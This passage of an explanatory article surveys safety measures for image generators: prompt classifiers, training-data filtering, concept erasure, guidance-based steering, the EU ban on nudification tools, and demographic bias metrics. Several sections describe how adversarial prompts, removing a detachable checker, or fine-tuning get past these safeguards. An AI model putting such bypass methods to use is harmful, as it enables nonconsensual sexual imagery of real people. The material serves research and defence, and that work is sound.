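CLIP's text embeddings don't separate the two groups well enough for this, because nobody trained them for it. Zhang and colleagues leave CLIP frozen and add a small network that maps each embedding to a new one. They train this network on prompts labeled malicious or benign so that malicious prompts end up near one another and away from the benign ones. The paper treats its scores as distances in one formula and as similarities in the accompanying algorithm. In terms of similarities, the loss for a malicious prompt is

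$$L=-\log\frac{e^{a/\tau}}{e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}},$$

where $a$ is the prompt's similarity to malicious examples, $b$ is its similarity to benign ones, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. With $\tau=0.1$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.4$, the loss is about 0.13. If the similarities are the other way round, it is about 2.13, so training pushes the prompt towards the malicious group. For a benign prompt, $a$ and $b$ swap roles.

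A second small network takes the two neighborhood scores and produces a number $u$, which the software converts into a safety score:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A score near 1 means the prompt looks benign. If $u$ is −2, the score is 0.12. The image model runs normally when the score is at or above a set threshold.

When the score is below the threshold, the system generates the image but doesn't show it yet. It divides the image's latent into a grid and adds noise to one patch at a time. After each change, it decodes the latent and measures how far the image's similarity to the nearest harmful concepts has dropped. A large drop means the patch contributed much of the harmful content. The system then picks the cutoff that best splits the patches into two groups, blurs those with large drops, and shows the user the image with the rest unchanged. An 8-by-8 grid would require 64 extra decodings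 for every flagged request, which is a lot of added computation for a busy service.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts and reported the percentage reduction compared with the unprotected model.

| Test prompts | Image safety checker | Disciplined Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 931 nudity-related prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts by real users | 74.7 | 96.7 |
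| Adversarial prompts in natural language | 71.2 | 99.5 |
| Adversarial prompts with invented words | 71.4 | 98.4 |
| NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 sexually explicit prompts | 72.9 | 99.7 |

These are large improvements, but the test somewhat favors the new system. The adversarial prompts came from earlier research and weren't adapted to this filter, even though the design is supposed to resist such adaptation. The test also used NudeNet to count body parts in pictures the system had already blurred, and NudeNet may miss a blurred nude that is still obvious to a person. The system is meant to hide its yes-or-no answer, but an attacker can infer from a blurred patch that it found something, and roughly where. The comparison with neighborhoods seems the more promising half of the idea, because a service could use it with any response, including an ordinary refusal.

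### Photographs of real people

Many of the most harmful failures have involved plainly worded requests. In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that users traded techniques in a Reddit thread whose title described explicit images from Gemini as "so easy".

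A few weeks later the same practice caused a public scandal when users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, to undress people in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children. X halted the image-editing feature on January 14, 2026, though the tool remained available to paying users, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. OpenAI and Google tightened their own safeguards in response. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later.

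The Grok figures cover "sexualized" images, a wider class than explicit ones, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's half a percent. They do show how much depends on the company, which can apply every layer described above or leave them out. Better detection of adversarial prompts doesn't help if a service carries out plain requests to undress people.

### What counts as explicit?

On October 1, 2026, The Guardian published a test in which several chatbots edited simulated portraits of women. They removed a hijab when asked, but ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a dress. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI often treated removing religious clothing as a simple styling change.

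If "explicit" means nudity and sexual imagery, the assistants behaved consistently. A picture of a woman's hair is not explicit, and a detector such as NudeNet isn't designed to flag it. But the main objection to a fake nude is that it exposes a person in a way she didn't agree to, and a woman who wears a hijab in public may have the same objection to a picture of her without it.

However, a service usually can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented to the edit, so a ban on removing headscarves would also stop a woman from editing her own portrait. With nudity, companies can accept blocking consensual edits and refuse nearly everyone. OpenAI has a separate category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, and a faked picture of a woman without her hijab could arguably belong there. OpenAI would have to decide that as a matter of policy, since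 improving the accuracy of a nudity classifier wouldn't settle it.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic fake images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

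Under the official wording, available in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is liable if the system's purpose is to make such material. A provider is also liable if the system has another purpose but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image editor that undresses people on a basic request would fall under this second rule. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, not if they get it by accident.

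The recitals (explanatory section) of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and handling complaints. Providers don't have to adopt them all. Their safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A company whose tool is meant for making intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

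The definition of "intimate parts" is narrow, covering the genitals, pubic area and anus, along with exposed buttocks and female breasts. The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly nude people that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. The bikini edits that WIRED described, and edits that remove a hijab, would therefore generally be legal under this provision, though other laws may still apply. The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish bodies or people who can't be identified.

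Liability is harder to determine for open-weight models because the articles don't define "significant technical modification", and a user can often switch off a separate safety checker by changing a few lines of code. If a court decides that this change isn't significant, a developer who relies on a detachable checker may be liable for what the model does without it. But the recitals allow for differences in how systems are released and specifically mention open-source releases, so the outcome is uncertain.

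Companies that break the EU's ban on AI nudification apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover, and national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) cites research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU.

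The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) suggests why it asked Apple and Google. In October, the project's test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 nudification apps in the two companies' stores, although both companies prohibit them. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, so many that the apps probably include general photo and video editors that can also undress people. When Apple and Google removed apps from their stores, the copies already on the test phones still worked.

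## Can explicit content be kept out of the model itself?

A user who downloads an open-weight model can delete its safety checker, so developers have looked for protection that is part of the model. They can remove explicit pictures from the training data or alter the finished model to stop it from producing them. Filtering the data seems more thorough, since a model that was never trained on nudes should have trouble generating them. Researchers had trouble determining how much filtering helps, because many developers keep their data private and their models differ in too many other ways.

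### No Safe Dose

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, got round this by training one model repeatedly on different mixtures of images. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, uses flow matching and gets its embeddings from a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. LlavaGuard, the policy-based judge described earlier, marked 96,000 of 7.94 million captioned images, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe. Its categories cover nudity and sexual content, but also violence, hate, weapons, self-harm and disasters.

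The team then built seven training sets and kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps.

| Training images | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe images | Unsafe rate of the trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| About 8 million (original mix) | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 |
| 8.2 million | 5.0 | 412,000, with duplicates | 25.5 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6 | 829,000, with duplicates | 26.4 |
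| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 |

Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones. The rates in the table are from LlavaGuard, but Llama Guard 3 Vision, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion safety checker also classified the same images. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the share of outputs flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent across the four classifiers. With all four, the rate rose as the unsafe share of the training images went from 0 to 1.2 to 5 percent.

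Most of the rise occurs while unsafe images are still a small share of the mix. The first 1.2 percent adds 4 points, and going from 5 to 9.6 percent adds less than 1. The difference between the filtered and original mixes persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. Over 25 measurements each, the filtered models averaged 17.7 percent and the unfiltered ones 21.8 percent. Single measurements of the filtered models ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent, so the 16.6 in the table is approximate.

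Filtering worked better on explicit content than on unsafe content generally. Removing the unsafe training images cut the overall rate of unsafe output by about a fifth, but cut nudity and sexual content by about a third, from 7.7 to 5.1 percent of all output. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training images, yet removing them lowered that category's share of output by only 0.8 points. A plausible reason is that a model needs nude images to learn what a naked body looks like, but can learn the shape of a gun from pictures that LlavaGuard classifies as safe.

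### Proportion or count?

The unsafe rate seems to depend more on the share of unsafe images in the training data than on their number. Two of the training sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. The unsafe rate was 20.6 percent when these images were mixed into 8 million pictures and 26.2 percent when they were mixed into 1 million. When the unsafe share stayed at 1.2 percent but the number of unsafe images fell from 96,000 to 12,100, the rate barely changed (20.6 and 21.5 percent, a difference that could be chance). The set of 100,000 pictures doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because it is too small to train a good model.

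Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million image views. A model with 8 million pictures was therefore trained on each image about 3 times, and a model with 1 million about 26 times, so the smaller set also exposed the model to the unsafe pictures eight times as often. To test whether proportion or repetition explained the results, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a set with 0.6 percent unsafe images and continued for twice the usual length. The unsafe rate barely changed, going from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, while doubling the unsafe share at the usual length added 1.6 points. This favors proportion as the explanation, although the evidence comes from a single training run.

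This means that removing a given fraction of unsafe pictures should help about as much with 1 million images as with 8 million, and that dilution also helps. Adding about 7 million safe pictures to the same 96,000 unsafe ones lowered the rate by 5.6 points.

### Why safe prompts stay near 1 percent

On the 1,000 safe prompts, all seven models had unsafe rates between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, with no relation to the training mix. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to classifier error. The rate rose only on the adversarial prompts, from 18.3 percent with no unsafe training images to 29.2 percent when 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe.

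The training objective explains most of this, because an unsafe picture with an accurate caption mainly changes what the model draws for similar captions. Much of the data in this experiment had detailed captions written by AI models. Ordinary web captions are looser, and a model trained on them can behave worse. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a country's name followed by "body", which is ambiguous but not a request for nudity. Across 50 countries, 35 percent of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75 percent. Of the 100 training images closest to the prompt for Japan, 90 were explicit. The 1 percent figure may therefore not apply to models trained on raw web captions.

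### The unsafe images that remain

Oddly, a model trained on no unsafe images still produced them for about one prompt in six. LlavaGuard might have missed some, so the researchers rebuilt the training set from images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This discarded another 14.7 percent of the data but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6 percent. The data might also have been unusual, because FLUX and Midjourney had generated all of it. But a new model trained on 1.5 million filtered web images did worse, with an unsafe rate of 23.1 percent.

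In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the unsafe images to the text encoder, which had been trained separately on web data. They withdrew that explanation after a test in which they calculated the average difference between the embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts and subtracted that direction from every prompt's embedding. This didn't lower the rate of unsafe images, which was 16.8 percent with the direction removed and 15.6 percent without the change. In the revised version, they suggest that the denoiser assembles unsafe images from harmless parts, much as it can draw an astronaut on a horse without an example in its training data.

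This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on elimination. Removing one direction doesn't rule out the encoder, since the relevant information could be spread over many directions.

Some of the remaining images may also be false alarms. After a quarter of its training, the filtered model had an unsafe rate of 33.5 percent, about twice its final rate. It is very unlikely that the model was better at drawing nudity then. LlavaGuard was more likely flagging badly formed bodies, and a small model still draws some of these at the end of training.

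The same prompt could also produce a safe image on one run and an unsafe one on another. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each, 57 percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40 percent sometimes did and 2 percent always did. A developer therefore couldn't remove the problem by finding and blocking the prompts that fail.

### SafeCLIP

Replacing the text encoder did lower the rate. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to redirect unsafe content while preserving the arrangement of its other embeddings. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which proposes a successor, the training set contains 169,000 groups of four items: a harmless picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. After this training, an explicit prompt should get an embedding close to that of a harmless one, so the denoiser draws something harmless.

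Friedrich and colleagues trained their model from scratch with three different encoders. The table gives the unsafe rates in percent.

| Text encoder | No unsafe training images | Original mix (1.2 percent unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

The paper emphasizes the fall from 16.6 to 9.6 percent, but part of that comes from switching to CLIP itself. The safety training accounts for the drop from 14.7 to 9.6 percent, which is still larger than the gain from filtering the data. Filtering helped by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so its benefit adds to that of safety training.

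SafeCLIP will be hard to use in many of the newest image models, because their text encoder is a large language model and nobody has made a well-tested equivalent for those. A developer also has to choose the encoder before the main training begins, since the denoiser learns to work with that encoder's embeddings.

### How far do these results carry?

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, and in this study that undid much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe, and every model's unsafe rate rose. The rate went from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the filtered model and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the one with the original mix, so the filtered model's advantage shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The SafeCLIP model's rate rose by about as much but stayed about 6 points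 below that of the comparable T5-Gemma model. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models draw everything more realistically, including unsafe scenes.

The experiment has other limits. Nine out of ten prompts were adversarial, so 16.6 percent is far above what ordinary users would encounter. LlavaGuard both labeled the training data and judged the output, so any kind of unsafe picture it overlooks stays in the training set and goes uncounted in the results. The other classifiers agreed with it, which makes this less worrying. A model three times as large gave nearly the same rates (16.3 and 19.7 percent), but 8 million training images is tiny next to the billions that some developers use. The team also didn't test training on a reward.

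The same paper compares 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 and Z-Image. On these prompts, the unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. This pattern fits with developers filtering explicit pictures and paying less attention to other unsafe content.

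A rising rate doesn't have to mean that developers have become careless, because a model that follows prompts more closely will also follow bad prompts more closely. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes FLUX, reports that an outside firm tried to break each of its five open-weight FLUX.2 models before release. (Friedrich works there, so this charitable reading isn't entirely disinterested.)

### Removing children from the training data

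Removing child sexual abuse material from a model's training data may not prevent the model from generating it, because the model could still combine what it has learned about children and about adult sexual content. Child safety organizations have therefore recommended removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these organizations' recommendations.

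Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this would work. Because experiments with the real material would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from the training data, left in images of glasses, and measured how hard it was to generate a picture that combined the two.

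Detecting children in the images was already difficult. The researchers tried more than 20 automatic methods, and the best one found 94 percent of the children but wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without any. They applied it to two datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images and trained models from scratch on the remaining images. The filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset, but an estimated 519,000 pictures of children remained in the larger one.

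Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success. People who could only send prompts, as with a closed-weight model, needed at most 12, which corresponds to a success rate of about 22 percent per attempt. The children in the pictures did look older, about 15 on average instead of between 7 and 8. The researchers call this limited protection. They found no protection for open-weight models, because people who can alter the weights can put back what the filter took out. They conclude that this would be true even of a perfect filter.

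Stricter filtering of the training data can stop prompts from producing the filtered content. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model that couldn't produce people at all after its developers had removed all pictures of people from the training data, though few users would want such a model.

Even the narrower filter made the model worse in ordinary use. With the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures had children in them. Its pictures of a "woman" or a "mother" looked more like paintings, and the mothers were older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

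A standard measure of image quality showed almost none of this. That weakens the claim in *No Safe Dose* that filtering caused no loss of quality, which was based on three standard measures. Averages over thousands of everyday captions wouldn't reveal that a model had become bad at medical illustrations or classical nudes, and the paper reports no tests of either.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

The other approach leaves the training data alone and steers the finished model. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the guidance formula with a second text $s$, a list of unwanted things such as nudity, violence and cruelty:

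$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,\big[\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_s-\epsilon_\varnothing\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the denoiser's noise estimates for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the unwanted list. Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary guidance. The factor $\mu$ determines how strongly each entry of the latent moves away from the unwanted content:

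$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;k\,|\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s|\big)&\text{if }\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s<\lambda,\\[2pt] 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ selects the entries to change and $k$ sets the strength. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a factor that never exceeds 1.)

In the earlier example, an entry was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and a guidance strength of 5 gave 1.7. If the estimate for the unwanted list is 0.6, the difference is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This is below the threshold $\lambda=0.01$, and with $k=1000$, $\mu$ reaches its limit of 1. $\gamma$ is then 0.4, and the result is 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.3, so the entry moves in the opposite direction. If the estimate for the unwanted list is 0.1, the difference is 0.4, $\mu$ is 0 and the entry stays at 1.7.

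The method usually intervenes only after several steps, so that the composition of the picture is already in place. It also carries over part of the correction from earlier steps. It has four settings, from weak to maximum. For a prompt that would have produced a nude, the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

To test it, they assembled I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. Many later papers also use it. They searched an online gallery for 26 terms related to hate, violence, sex and similar subjects, and collected the prompts behind the resulting images. A text classifier rated only 1.5 percent of these prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them. The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged, with ten images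 per prompt.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | All I2P prompts | Sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39 | 35 |
| The unwanted list as a negative prompt | 18 | 12 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29 | 23 |
| Medium | 19 | 14 |
| Strong | 13 | 9 |
| Maximum | 9 | 6 |

The negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted list, did slightly better than the medium setting but changes the picture more. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that Q16's false alarms alone could account for the remaining 9 percent, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all the unwanted content.

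They also report that users slightly preferred the protected pictures, but the evidence is weak. About 63 percent of the judgments rated the protected picture as better or equal in quality, which is what one would expect from people with no preference if a quarter of the comparisons were ties.

This kind of guidance only works if the denoiser has learned what the unwanted content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all of it from the training data. In their tests, though, the method worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, so filtering and guidance don't seem to conflict much in practice. A more serious drawback is that someone running an open-weight model can leave the guidance out.

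### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) moves the same idea into the weights. The method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of a concept and no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a second copy to give a different answer when the prompt is the unwanted concept $s$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,s)-\epsilon_E\rVert^2\right],$$

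$$\epsilon_E=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,s)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The frozen teacher has weights $\theta^*$ and the copy in training has weights $\theta$. The target $\epsilon_E$ is the teacher's estimate for the empty prompt, pushed away from the concept with strength $\eta$. If one entry of the teacher's estimate is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.6 for the concept, a strength of 1 gives a target of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. After enough training, the copy produces the target estimate without any special software on the user's side. *Receler* (2023) trains towards the same kind of target but puts the change into small added modules.

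*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found its method for erasing concepts about as effective at removing sexually explicit content as Safe Latent Diffusion and training on censored data. It also claimed that users could not bypass the erasure, even with access to the model's weights.

Some later methods weaken the link between the text and the image inside the denoiser. Others calculate the new weights directly with a formula, which researchers also do to reduce demographic bias. Developers can also train a model by rewarding harmless output.

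### Do erased concepts come back?

Research cited in *ACE* (2025) contradicts the claim of permanence, showing that adversarial prompts often bring back concepts that seemed to be gone. A possible reason is that the loss function trains the model's response to the name of a concept, while knowledge of what the concept looks like may survive elsewhere in the weights.

Erasure may also not survive later training. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes it as fragile under fine-tuning and notes that research on erasure methods has paid little attention to whether the effect lasts. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on harmless pictures raised the unsafe rate of a model that had never trained on a flagged image. It may well do the same to a model that trained on many flagged images and then had its response to a few words changed.

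Erasure can also damage a model's other abilities. According to *All but One* (2023), Erased Stable Diffusion tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout and content of pictures that don't involve the concept. The paper found similar faults in several of its successors, including unintended changes to related concepts.

The same trade-off appears in newer models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) takes safety information from language models and uses it to steer image models during sampling. On I2P, the version with the largest reduction in unsafe output often had lower image quality and a weaker match to prompts. As the steering got stronger, the output of the fast version of FLUX.1 got only slightly worse, while that of the fast version of Z-Image deteriorated quickly. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that works for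 one model will work for another.

The unsafe rate doesn't reach zero either. *Keep It CALM* (2026) selects the unsafe categories relevant to each prompt and suppresses only those. On 379 prompts from I2P, it reduced the average unsafe rate from 37.8 to 15.9 percent, the best result of the methods compared. This isn't comparable with the 9 percent that Safe Latent Diffusion achieved in 2022, because the prompts and evaluation were different. *Keep It CALM* also cut the success rate of adversarial prompts on four recent models by 41 to 69 percent.

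### Open models in circulation

Most of these experiments use a few well-known models, but people download thousands of altered versions. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of attack to test more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

They first show that counting every image a detector flags greatly overstates the risk. Under attack, a model often produces an image that no longer matches the request, or a distorted one that a classifier flags anyway. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the image is unsafe, visually plausible and faithful to what the attacker wanted. Friedrich and colleagues had the same problem when long fine-tuning ruined one model's images and LlavaGuard flagged the resulting artifacts.

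By the stricter count, many of the models stayed fairly safe even though nobody had added explicit safeguards. *No Safe Dose* reported a bleaker result, with fine-tuning making all seven models less safe. The stricter count may explain part of the difference, and the hundreds of people who alter these models also use very different data and methods.

The survey also identified a group of high-risk models. Some were openly made for explicit content. Others looked harmless, and only systematic testing revealed their unsafe behavior, so a model's description isn't enough to judge its safety. Han and colleagues reported the high-risk cases to Hugging Face.

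## How is demographic bias measured, and how large is it?

To measure demographic bias, researchers generate many images from each of a set of prompts that don't specify demographics, then use a classifier to count the people shown by perceived gender, race, skin tone or age. They compare each group's share with a reference, such as an equal share or the group's share of the actual workforce.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) measured demographic bias in two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Each model made 400 images per prompt, and DeepFace, a face-analysis program, classified the people by gender and race. Gemini drew women 93.7 percent of the time, while GPT Image drew men 70.6 percent of the time. DeepFace classified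 about 96 percent of the people from each model as white, and it classified no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

Averages can hide skews like these. Pooling the two models gives 61.5 percent women, which looks like a mild skew. GPT Image's results also varied between prompts, with 99.2 percent men for "a human being" and 27.5 percent for "someone".

Skin tone is harder to measure than gender because lighting changes pixel colors. Balestri corrected each image's colors using its background, left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and matched the main skin color to the nearest shade on standard scales. Blush on the generated women's cheeks still affected the measurements.

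Two papers from 2023 helped establish this kind of audit. Bianchi and colleagues found that models tended to depict "attractive" people as white and "poor" people as people of color (as reported by Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024, in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*). Luccioni and colleagues examined generated images for about 150 occupations and found that they showed mostly white people and men.

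### Statistical parity distance

Researchers often reduce the counts to a single number. Statistical parity distance measures how far the group shares are from equal:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(p_i-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of images that show group $i$. Suppose a model makes 16 portraits, and a classifier sorts them into four skin-tone groups of 12, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Subtracting the equal share of 0.25 from each gives 0.5, −0.125, −0.1875 and −0.1875. The squares of these differences add up to 0.336, so the distance is about 0.58. The distance would be 0 with four portraits in each group and about 0.87 with all 16 in one group.

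*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) used this measure with four skin-tone groups. On portraits of people in 100 occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.575, about as lopsided as the 12, 2, 1, 1 example.

Small samples inflate the distance. A balanced model would typically score about 0.2 on 16 images, because chance rarely produces exactly four portraits per group.

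### Normalized entropy

Normalized entropy runs in the opposite direction, from 0 when everyone belongs to one group to 1 when all groups are equal:

$$h=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i}{\log k}.$$

A group with no images adds nothing to the sum. The 12, 2, 1, 1 example scores 0.59. (That this is close to its distance of 0.58 is a coincidence.)

Entropy falls slowly for moderate skews and steeply when a group nearly disappears. With two genders, a split of 70 to 30 scores 0.88, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and a split of 99 to 1 scores 0.08. Neither entropy nor statistical parity distance shows which group dominates, so a model that draws only men gets the same score as one that draws only women.

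### HoloFair

*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses normalized entropy to test models with two kinds of prompts. The default prompts ask for a person without further description. The loaded prompts add a word that might trigger a stereotype, as in "a professional person". The other eight words are "aggressive", "compassionate", "gentle", "intelligent", "poor", "successful", "trustworthy" and "unprofessional". They come from a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly by competence and warmth. (The same paper introduces Fair-GRPO, a method for training models to be more balanced.)

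The calculation has three steps:

1. The model makes 6,000 images from 300 default prompts. The benchmark calculates the normalized entropy for gender, age and race, multiplies the three values and takes the cube root. This is the default score.
2. The model makes 1,000 images for each loaded word, and each word gets a score in the same way. The loaded score is the 10th percentile of the nine results, which lies between the worst and second-worst words.
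3. The overall score is the square root of the default score times the loaded score.

SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) has default entropies of 0.997 for gender, 0.652 for age and 0.844 for race, which give a default score of 0.82. For "successful", the entropies fall to 0.469, 0.190 and 0.196, and the score is 0.26. A gender entropy of 0.469 means that about nine in ten of the people generated for "successful" were the same gender. SDXL's loaded score is 0.29, so its overall score is 0.48.

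The table gives the results for all eight models. Higher scores mean more balance, and the gender, age and race columns cover the default prompts.

| Model | Gender | Age | Race | Default score | Loaded score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Show-o | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bagel | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
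| SANA-1.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Harmon | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| SDXL | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Blip3-o | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

SDXL is the most balanced model on default prompts such as "a person", so an audit that used only those would have ranked it first, but it is the second worst on loaded prompts. FLUX.1-dev is fifth on default prompts, but its balance hardly changes on loaded ones, so it ranks first overall.

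Half of the models are close to gender balance by default. Race scores vary the most. Blip3-o's score of 0.15 means that at least 93 percent of the people it generated belonged to one racial group. Most age scores are near 0.63, the score for an even split between two of the three age groups with none in the third.

HoloFair scores gender, age and race separately, so it can miss skews in how they combine. A model that drew only young women and elderly men, in equal numbers, would have a perfect gender score and an age score of 0.63, which is also the age score of several models in the table. The benchmark covers only portraits of one person, and none of the eight models tested is among the newest.

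### Are fairer models also safer?

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models for both demographic bias and unsafe content. It measures fairness with normalized KL divergence. When the target is equal shares, this is 1 minus the normalized entropy, so 0 means perfect balance. For safety, it uses 1,787 prompts on subjects such as sex, hate and violence, and reports the share of images that its own classifier, ImageGuard, classifies as safe. The table shows eight of the models.

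| Model | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew | Safe images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 83 |
| Playground v2.5 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 64 |
| LlamaGen | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 60 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 53 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 53 |
| PixArt-α | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Vila-u | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 36 |

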